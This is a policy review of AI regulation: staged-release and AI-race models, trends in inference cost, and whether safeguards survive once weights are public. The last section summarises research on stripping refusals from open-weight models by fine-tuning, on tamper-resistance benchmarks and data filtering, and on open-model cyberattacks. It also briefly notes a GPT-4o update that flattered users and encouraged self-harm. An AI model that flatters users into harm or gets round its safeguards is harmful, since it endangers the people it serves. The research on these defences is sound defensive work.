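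Gibson and Tang conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution, then monitor how the rules perform and reopen decisions when new evidence arrives. This matches the version of the example in which the government could recover half the cost. Following this advice is harder than it sounds, because the interest groups and proud legislators described in the *National Law Review* will be there when a rule comes up for review.

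### Testing first, then approving

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) considers releasing an AI to part of the population first, instead of releasing it to everyone or holding it back. The paper's economic model has two periods, one developer and a population of households. Nobody knows how much harm the AI will do to people other than its users, and the developer is more optimistic about this than the regulator. A partial release in the first period may reveal how harmful the AI is, and is more likely to do so if it reaches more people.

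The regulator should allow immediate release to everyone if the net benefit to one more user at least equals the expected harm that user does to everybody, or u − h ≥ (N + χ) × e. Here u is what the AI is worth to a user, h is the harm the user can expect to suffer, and e is the expected harm that each additional user does to each of the N households. The developer's own exposure to that harm counts as χ households. An unregulated developer leaves out N and uses its own lower estimate of e, so it releases too much.

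If the AI doesn't meet this condition, the regulator should require a limited test. The test should have more testers if the information is likely to be valuable, and fewer if each tester is likely to cause much harm. After the test the regulator either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

Economists usually recommend taxing a company for the harm it causes. Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes work poorly here because the two sides disagree about the risk. An optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much tax on future damage, so the tax doesn't deter it. A tax set in advance would have to vary with the developer's private opinion of the risk, so developers could pay less by pretending to be pessimistic. The test-and-approve rule doesn't require knowing what the developer believes, and it works even when the damage exceeds what the developer could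 pay.

Similar schemes already exist. Britain's financial regulator began letting companies try new products on limited groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have since followed. The paper also cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release. Anthropic did this voluntarily, but the proposed rule would be compulsory.

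The scheme's main weakness is that it relies on being able to withdraw a model. When a first-period release can't be reversed, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best policy is to allow models that meet the condition above and forbid the rest. A government can still run a trial of a model hosted on the developer's servers, because the developer can cut off access, but it can't run one by releasing the weights. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that harm is proportional to the number of users, which suits misinformation or fraud better than a biological weapon, where one tester could be enough to cause the harm.

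### When a rival may not wait

A rival can take away the options that a government keeps open by waiting. If one country or company delays an advanced AI system and another deploys one first, the one that waited may have lost the chance to decide anything.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, revised from a 2025 paper) models a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work people can. Deploying AGI costs I. With probability π, the AGI is safe and worth V to the two countries together, and the country that comes second gets a share S of that value. If it is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe in which each country loses D.

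| Choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Deploy first | (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I |
| Let the rival deploy first | S × π × V − (1 − π) × D |

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both rows, so it cancels out when a country compares the two choices. The size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect the decision. A country will deploy first once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S) × π).

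Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. The first country to deploy it gains V if it is safe, and the other gains nothing. Deploying lowers the leader's payoff by 10, and a catastrophe lowers each country's payoff by 100. These figures are invented, but the formulas are Tan's. Each country will race to deploy once V is above 12.5, but the leader's average payoff is positive only when V is above 37.5, and the two countries' combined average payoff only when V is above 62.5. If V is 30, deploying first is worth −6 and coming second is worth −20, so each country races to deploy even though it expects a loss.

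Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". It widens as the catastrophe gets worse. If D doubles to 200, the leader's break-even point rises from 37.5 to 62.5, but the point where countries start deploying stays at 12.5. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to wait.

The result is worse if each country thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. Suppose a country puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80% and its rival's at 70%. If D is 100, it will deploy for any positive V, because it believes going first reduces the risk to the world. A larger possible catastrophe makes it even more eager to go first.

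Tan's first remedy is liability that falls only on the country that deploys. The country would put money into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before deploying, and would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The liability has to be 2D (200 in the example) to make countries as cautious as they would be if they considered each other's losses. Tan acknowledges that no country could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but smaller sums would still discourage hasty deployment, and the full amount may be possible for disasters that people would survive. In the equation, the country is liable only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, whereas the proposed bond would penalise any uncertified deployment. It is also unclear who could make a powerful state pay.

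The second remedy is to share the prize, such as through a treaty that gives the loser part of the winner's gains. In the example, giving the second country a 40% share would delay deployment until V reached 62.5. With an equal split, neither country would have any reason to go first. Tan recommends combining the two remedies. Inspections would help early in the race by showing each country that its rival wasn't close, but they could cause a last-minute sprint once one country was close.

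This alarming result follows largely from comparing deploying first only with letting the rival deploy first. Tan leaves out the possibility that neither deploys, which in the example with V at 30 would be worth 0 to each country, better than either −6 or −20. Tan defends the omission by arguing that the race is already under way and each side must expect the other to continue. Tan also finds the model consistent with the United States and China speeding up in 2024 and 2025 despite researchers' warnings, but countries that thought a catastrophe unlikely would have sped up too. Although the paper belongs to the real options tradition, Tan leaves calculating the value of waiting to future research.

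### When a shared danger makes restraint stable

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) include the possibility that both countries hold back. Each country chooses between a steady pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance of winning is x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose the same amount, c.

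If the other country keeps a steady pace, accelerating raises a country's average prize by (0.5 − x) × (A − B) but brings a loss of c. If the gain is larger than c, both will accelerate even though both would be better off if neither did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, neither has a reason to accelerate as long as the other holds back. With a first prize (A) of 100, a second prize (B) of 20 and a 20% chance of winning from behind (x), the gain is 24, so any shared loss above 24 makes restraint stable.

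Racing is also stable. If the other country is already accelerating, both countries will incur c whatever the first one does, so c cancels out just as D does in Tan's model. Both papers therefore conclude that a country sure its rival will race does best to race too, but they disagree about whether it has to be sure of that. For Abraham and colleagues, the task is to get both countries to expect restraint, which requires a shared view of the danger and some way to check compliance.

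They also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI could arrive in any round. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime, because a country that cheats then loses more when cooperation breaks down. They simplify a good deal by assuming that the two countries are identical, see the risks in the same way, and face no greater danger when both accelerate than when one does.

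In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly describe the race as a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the beliefs that make racing attractive also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. Root's RAND study also finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) analyzes how far such a race would go. Two companies keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. Further progress raises a company's profits but risks a disaster that ends all profits for both. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning money from what they have built. The companies therefore have something to protect, unlike the loser in Tan's model, who gets almost nothing.

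If each company can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, the race always ends at a limited level of technology. Suppose another month of progress would raise a company's profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of losing everything. If its rival has stopped, the company will want to stop too. The rival knows this, so it can safely stop first. The companies go at least as far as a monopolist would, and may go further.

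If a company takes too long to notice that its rival has stopped, stopping first no longer ends the race in time. Both companies may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. Faster detection prevents this, but the companies may still go slightly past the safe point because each would prefer to stop second.

The outcome also depends on how much the companies trust each other. If each thinks its rival is fairly likely to be the kind that never stops, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the companies may stop immediately or race until disaster, and more transparency can do harm because it tempts each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused, but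 Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

These models can't show which kind of race is happening now, because nobody has measured the quantities in them. They suggest that rapid self-improvement would make restraint harder, because it could increase the advantage of coming first, bring AGI closer and leave less time to notice what a rival is doing. Gradual progress would make it safer to wait, but only for governments that can see whether their rivals are waiting too. Inspection methods take time to develop and negotiate, so governments would need to start on them well before anyone is close to deploying.

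## Will the most capable AI be cheap or expensive to run?

People who disagree about this are often talking about different costs. The price of a fixed level of ability, such as passing a particular exam, has been falling very quickly. The cost of the best performance available can rise at the same time, because newer models do more work on each task. For example, a problem that cost $100 to solve last year might cost $8 today, while a company might pay $1,000 to solve a harder one that no model could solve last year.

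When the worry is misuse, policy depends on how long it takes a dangerous ability to become cheap after it first appears. If only a few large organisations can afford it at first, software companies can use the delay to fix flaws, and legislators can use it to pass rules. Much of this work could be done in five years but not in six months.

### The price of a fixed ability

AI companies usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Cheaper tokens don't guarantee cheaper answers, because a model may use more of them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) therefore tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The study, done for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that this price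 fell by about 47% a quarter, to about a thirteenth of its starting level after a year.

One of the benchmarks is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did just as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is falling by 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Older estimates from Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

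Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year. After Zhu adjusted for model quality, prices fell by about half each year. Much of the difference is probably because Zhu follows prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can reach a given score. A criminal who wanted a particular ability would look for the cheapest model that had it, so Roodman and Bye's faster rate is probably the better guide to misuse.

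Both estimates rely on benchmarks, which can make cheap models look better than they are. For instance, if test questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model may have memorised the answers. When Zhu left out benchmarks with signs of leaks, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated yearly change in price shifted by about two-thirds. Companies may also sell access at a loss, so their prices may understate what a thief would pay to run a stolen model on rented chips.

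### The cost of the best performance

Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price of a token fell. If a token costs half as much but a model uses three times as many, the task costs 50% more.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord studied the cost of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. The evaluation group METR measures an agent by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, in hours of work for a human expert. Ord divided the agent's cost for a task of that length by the number of hours to get an hourly cost, much like a wage.

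The essay dates from December 2025, so its prices are out of date, but the pattern is still of interest. Agents became much more expensive near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At their cheapest, Grok 4 cost about $0.40 an hour and o3 about $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Agents with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that new abilities may be too expensive to use when they first appear.

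These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from one METR chart of a few models. Ord suspects that the chart overstates the cost of OpenAI's models, since METR based their prices on those of an older model. Dividing an agent's whole budget by its time horizon may also overstate the cost of an hour's typical work. A bigger budget can lengthen the horizon by letting the agent finish a few very long tasks, even if it completes tasks near the horizon for much less than the full budget.

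More recent figures show that heavy users are spending far more, but they don't show the cost of each task. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of the coding-agent work used by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. The researchers could have been giving the agents more tasks, longer tasks or both.

The supply of computing power is growing too. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

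More computing capacity won't make the best AI cheaper if demand grows even faster. Epoch AI expects that, if current trends continue, a shortage will raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. But it expects those smaller models to match today's best ones quickly, so any given ability could become cheap even if the best AI at the time stays expensive.

How much work a given supply of chips can do already depends heavily on the model. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough of today's top agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could match the hours of 8 billion employees, 11 to 57 times as many.

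### Why the best AI might become expensive

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay Ord wrote for the research organisation Forethought, explains how AI progress could come to depend on running costs. Until about 2024, developers improved their models mainly by using more computing power for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reports from leading companies then suggested that bigger pre-training runs were bringing only modest gains, perhaps because developers were running out of good text. Around the same time, OpenAI showed that its reasoning model o1 did better on a hard mathematics test when it used more computation per answer.

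If developers rely on longer reasoning instead of bigger pre-training runs, much of the cost moves from training to inference. Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two:

effective gain = P + 0.7 × I

P is the increase in pre-training computation and I is the increase in inference computation, both counted in factors of ten, so a hundredfold increase counts as 2. Ten times more inference computation (I = 1) is equivalent to P = 0.7, or about five times more pre-training computation, because 10 to the power of 0.7 is about 5.

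In the studies behind the rule, estimates of the value of a tenfold increase in inference range from 0.5 to 1, and the uncertainty grows quickly for larger increases.

| Increase in inference | Equivalent pre-training at 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 times | 5 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 25 times | 100 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 630 times | 10,000 times |

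*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a later version for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), leaves out the formula. It keeps the range of 3 to 10 times for a tenfold increase and adds that the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. The rule is therefore unreliable for very large increases, although developers keep finding ways to use more inference before the gains stop.

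Extra inference also helps most when a computer can check the answer, as in some mathematics and programming, or when a person would need a long time to reason through the problem. A user can spend 1,000 times more on one hard problem and nothing extra on the rest.

Ord was describing a possible future in which pre-training grew slowly or not at all. But Bengio and colleagues project much more expensive training runs for the next generation of models, so developers may be expanding both training and inference.

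### What high running costs would change

After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run copies of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that there could be millions of copies. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, a developer that could have run 1 million copies can run only 10,000, or run all 1 million at a hundredth of the speed. Either way, a new model would have much less effect on the world in its first weeks.

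The first AI able to do a human's job might cost more than the human. Each tenfold increase in inference compute can raise the cost of running a system by up to ten times. Ord thinks this could give researchers time to study such a system, and political leaders time to see it demonstrated, before it transforms the economy. The high cost would also slow the feedback loop in which a developer uses the profits from AI workers to buy chips for more of them.

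If the most capable AI is expensive to run, stealing a model's weights would save a thief a smaller share of the total cost. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and running it at scale costs $10 billion a year (both figures are invented). A thief who ran it at that scale would avoid only the training cost, about 9% of the first year's total. Open-weight models would also be less useful to most people, and less dangerous as a way to spread harmful abilities, because every user would have to pay for a lot of inference.

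The GovAI version makes a weaker claim, saying only that high inference costs would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights and the risks of open-weight models. It makes an exception for people seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon, who may need good answers to only a few questions. If extra inference improves performance, more models can give those answers to anyone willing to pay for a few expensive runs. High costs would therefore be a better defence against misuse that requires many conversations, such as large-scale fraud.

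Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that an open-weight model produced working attacks on six versions of a popular web browser for about $1,000 each. The test was controlled, but many individuals could afford $1,000.

Ord also points out that a model with little pre-training could use extra inference to match one with far more, which weakens compute thresholds. The GovAI version says this complicates the thresholds but is not necessarily a reason to abandon them.

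### How expensive reasoning becomes cheap

These effects depend on developers using the extra inference to serve customers, but they can also use it in training. A developer might have a model reason at great length about thousands of problems, keep the best answers, and train another model to imitate them, a method called distillation. The developer pays for the long reasoning once, and the new model learns to give similar answers with less reasoning.

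Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The program combined a neural network, which judged moves quickly, with a search that used the network thousands of times to look ahead. The search made the program play better but took far more computation. DeepMind had the program play 25,000 games against itself using the search, then trained the network to predict the search's choices. The improved network made the next search better, and DeepMind repeated the process many times.

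After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero with search had a rating of 5,185, far above the best humans, who were in the low 3,000s. The network without search reached 3,055, about the level of a professional player. Training had given the network much of the benefit of a compute-heavy search, so it could play well without one.

Nobody knows how far this will work for language models. A computer can check who won a game of Go, but it can't check the answers to most questions people ask a language model. The process might also level off early or require a larger model at each round. The GovAI version adds that people should be doubtful because there was no known success with language models by October 2025. If repeated rounds did work, they could speed up AI progress as well as reduce its cost.

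But a single round is enough to lower running costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, notes that once a leading model can produce good reasoning, developers can train smaller models to imitate it. They can also train models to reason more concisely. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost was still about a third of o4-mini's.

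Distillation therefore reverses part of Ord's argument about weights. A model's weights are worth little without a large computing budget if the model has to reason at length for every user. But once a developer has distilled that reasoning into a smaller model, a thief who steals the smaller model gets the benefit without paying for the reasoning. Relaxing security for weights because the best AI is expensive to run could therefore prove to be a mistake within a year or two.

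Cheaper models may still be worse in ways that benchmarks miss. Epoch AI warns in its reply that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that models below some size may be unable to work well as general agents. Some abilities might therefore remain expensive, particularly those needed for long, unfamiliar tasks.

### How long the delay might last

If an ability first costs C, a user can pay A, and the price falls by a factor of f each year, the user can afford it after a delay of log(C/A) divided by log(f) years. The table applies this formula to a user who can pay $500.

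| Yearly fall in price | From $50,000 to $500 | From $5 million to $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Zhu's market-wide rate) | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye's rate after two years) | 3.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye's average) | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |

These figures assume a constant rate, but Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest at first. If the rate slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years, the fall from $50,000 to $500 takes only about 16 months.

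An attacker also needs access to a suitable model. A company can refuse to serve suspicious customers, so the attacker may have to wait for an open-weight model as capable as the company's. That wait is now fairly short for hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability.

Laws can easily take longer than this. Companies will have had three years and four months before the European Union's stand-alone high-risk duties apply. Over that period, a given ability would become about 5,000 times cheaper if its price fell 13-fold a year, and about 170 times cheaper even if it fell only 4.7-fold a year.

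A government should probably treat high running costs as only temporary protection against any particular misuse, because instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous after they become cheap to generate. High costs could matter for much longer in a contest between countries or companies, because each would want the best model and have to keep paying for it. The same technology could therefore count as cheap for terrorism and expensive for military rivalry.

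### Measurements that would settle the question

The most useful measurement would be the cost of each success at a dangerous task, including the cost of failed attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time, for example, costs about twice as much per success as per run. Testers would record this cost when a model first succeeded, then repeat the test every few months with the cheapest model that could do the task. The browser test gives one such cost, but identifying a trend would take several.

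METR could also show whether the best performance is becoming more expensive. Ord asks for a plot of hourly costs against release dates that covers more models and uses correct prices. If hourly costs kept rising relative to human wages, new abilities would probably start out expensive. Steady or falling hourly costs would suggest that even the first AI to reach a new ability might be cheap to use.

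Testers could check how well distillation works by giving small models long tasks that have never appeared online. If a small model matched last year's best model on benchmarks but failed these tasks, that would be evidence that high costs last longer than prices suggest.

The hardware also matters. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and chips, measures how many agents a system can run at once, at an acceptable speed, per megawatt of power. Multiplying that figure by the power available would give a rough limit on the number of copies a company or country could run.

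Outsiders can't easily measure how much inference developers use to train new models. A company could spend months distilling very expensive reasoning into a cheap model before releasing anything, and outsiders couldn't tell from public prices. Ord recommends requiring companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them soon. They would also have to disclose what it costs to run their unreleased models, to show how long high costs are likely to last.

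## Can safeguards survive once a model's weights are public?

A criminal who can afford to run a capable model still has to get it to help. A company that hosts a model controls its safeguards and can withdraw the model if it turns out to be harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month, which OpenAI can't take back.

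### Safeguards around a model and inside it

Account checks, filters and monitoring are safeguards around a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such safeguards as trivial to disable for open-weight models.

Once a model's weights are public, the only safeguards left are those the developer built into them. Usually the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, but it still has the knowledge to answer them if that training is undone. A developer can also keep the knowledge out of the model, or try to remove it after training, so that someone would first have to teach the model the material.

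Researchers call it tampering when an attacker changes a model to undo such safeguards. The best-studied kind is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. To measure how much fine-tuning a safeguard withstands, researchers count tokens of text or training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once.

### What counts as durable

No safeguard inside the weights can withstand unlimited effort, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. It is more useful to compare two costs:

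durability = cost of restoring the dangerous ability ÷ cost of getting the same ability another way

The attacker's other way to get the ability might be a different open-weight model, a hired expert or months of reading. Suppose an expert would charge $20,000 (all figures here are invented). If restoring the ability costs $200, durability is 0.01 and the safeguard hardly matters. If it costs $15,000, durability is 0.75 and tampering is still cheaper. If it costs more than $20,000, the attacker hires the expert instead, and strengthening the safeguard further achieves nothing.

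A safeguard that costs $15,000 to remove protects the public only until someone pays to remove it and posts the modified weights, which other attackers can then download for free. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### Training models to resist tampering

Around 2024, several research groups tried to train models so that later fine-tuning would fail. One method, TAR, simulated attacks during training so that the model would learn to withstand them. Another, circuit breaking, scrambled a model's internal processing of harmful material and left the rest alone. Researchers often reported that their defences survived thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples.

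The defences did much worse when people other than their designers attacked them. Casper and colleagues report that the best defence in such tests held for several hundred steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two re-evaluations which found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. A defence that stops the attacks its designers tried can still fail against slightly different ones, and an attacker needs only one that works.

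In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) looked systematically for such weaknesses in 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. They ran 40 trials of each of nine kinds of tampering on every model and scored the results from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing answers to harmful requests. Tampering could push every model's score above 0.74, including the five with added defences, while lowering its score on a general test by no more than a tenth. That limit matters because heavy tampering can produce a model that agrees to everything but can no longer give useful help.

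### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are easy to undo because the knowledge remains in the model. O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. Before training, a program searched the documents for terms linked to dangerous biology. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents meant for the final stage of training and kept the harmless ones. This two-stage filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

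The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on a set of harmless questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. The team then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This largely failed to restore the knowledge, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the older defences. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it didn't restore the missing biology in the filtered models.

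Filtering stopped working when the testers gave the model a passage containing the information it had never learned. Circuit breaking helped, but no defence worked when the testers both supplied passages and fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right documents may not need much help from a model. But a model might still save that person a lot of time by explaining the documents.

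The attacks were also cheap. Each took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. A government or a well-funded criminal group could spend thousands of times more. Casper and colleagues similarly note that even if a defence withstands thousands of training steps, running that many may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether attackers would struggle to collect suitable training text.

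Casper and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far suggests filtering training data works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking is a hard case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Results also seem to depend on how developers filter, since one attempt involving OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

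### New results in 2026

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the unwanted words from training documents, such as a paragraph about knee surgery in a document about football. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medical text as a harmless stand-in. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered out whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The models with word-level filtering also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, so missing knowledge need not make refusals worse.

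The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, not how hard it is to teach the model medicine afterwards. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured that difficulty in a similar experiment by counting the tokens of medical text each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion weights, a model with word-level filtering needed only 2.2 times as many tokens as one with document filtering.

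Glarou and Jaggi also tried suppressing medical knowledge during training. They removed the fifth of the text with the most medical content. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting part of the removed text. The table shows how many million tokens were needed to undo each defence. "Removal afterwards" means applying RMU, a standard knowledge-removal method, to a model with document filtering.

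| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Word-level filtering | Removal afterwards | Suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the smallest model about 3 times as hard to retrain as document filtering did, and the largest about 20 times as hard. This is encouraging, because the most capable models are far larger than these. But retraining the largest model still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text used to train it, or perhaps 20 books' worth, so an attacker could still do it cheaply.

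Differences in models, subjects and measurements may explain why document filtering failed after 0.1 million tokens here when O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 300 million. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted medical papers, and a model may improve at that partly by picking up the papers' style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that required particular facts. When Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned for longer, their suppressed models remained worse than the filtered ones on medical exam questions.

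Removing knowledge after training would be much more convenient, because a developer could wait until a test revealed a problem. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried this at the AI company Reflection on models with up to 8 billion weights. Their targets were harmless, such as facts about geography and the programming language Perl. No method they tested removed an ability durably while leaving related skills intact.

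In eight runs, removal cut a model's accuracy at completing geographical statements to between 47% and 60%, but the model still recognised every correct answer when asked about the same facts in yes-or-no form. With Perl, one broad edit worked slowly at first, then cut the share of problems solved from 46% to 11% in six training steps. Similar edits often damaged the model's ability in other programming languages before they had removed enough Perl. Narrow edits could remove Perl cleanly, but all five successful edits lost at least half their effect after fine-tuning on eight examples.

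Proud and Fram also found that a gentle edit can partly disappear when a developer saves the model in the less precise number format used for release. In some early runs, the change was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than during training. A developer who tests only the training copy could therefore publish a model that is less safe than the tests suggested.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a different approach, in which training concentrates a chosen kind of knowledge in particular weights that the developer can later delete. The developer could keep the full model for trusted users and publish the version without those weights. So far, researchers have tested the method by removing Spanish, or biology learned from Wikipedia, from small models.

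The evidence clearly shows that trained refusals can be removed. Missing knowledge is harder to restore, at least in small models and in subjects that depend on facts, but none of these experiments shows that its absence would stop an attacker with a large budget. Safeguards may also turn out to be fairly durable for biology but removable for hacking.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Bengio and colleagues judge that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. They say evidence is lacking on how well tamper-resistant methods work in the real world. OpenAI reported that versions of gpt-oss it deliberately fine-tuned for harm did not reach its threshold for high capability, but other research shows that attackers can disable safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples.

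In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. Epoch AI's October estimate of a 6-to-7-month gap in cyber ability is consistent with this. Strong safeguards on a closed model may therefore delay misuse by less than a year, unless the open-weight models that catch up with it have durable safeguards too.

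Bengio and colleagues describe one way to judge a release: by how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. They warn that many small increases can add up to a large one. Each developer in a long series might correctly argue that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before it.

At least one open-weight developer accepts that users can strip its safeguards. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that extra precautions should start at a lower level of ability for open-weight models than for closed ones. They also note that the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and modify, so the risk from those models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. This barrier will weaken if running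 costs fall.

### What a stripped model can do

An attacker who removes a model's safeguards gains only the abilities the model already has. If a model can't help anyone build a weapon, it doesn't matter much whether its refusals on the subject can be removed.

Open-weight models do well on written biology tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models were within five points of human experts' estimated score.

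Practical work may be different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. One plausible reason is that laboratory work requires manual skill and judgement that people can't easily get from written advice.

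The trial doesn't show that such models are safe to publish. A study of this size can miss a modest effect, and people with some training might benefit more than novices. AI models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. Even a model that is harmless when published may become more dangerous later, because others can add search tools, fine-tune it or have it reason for longer.

AI models already help hackers. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software designed to test an organisation's own defences with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to other models. The resulting agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. One of these tools, Artex,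 was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

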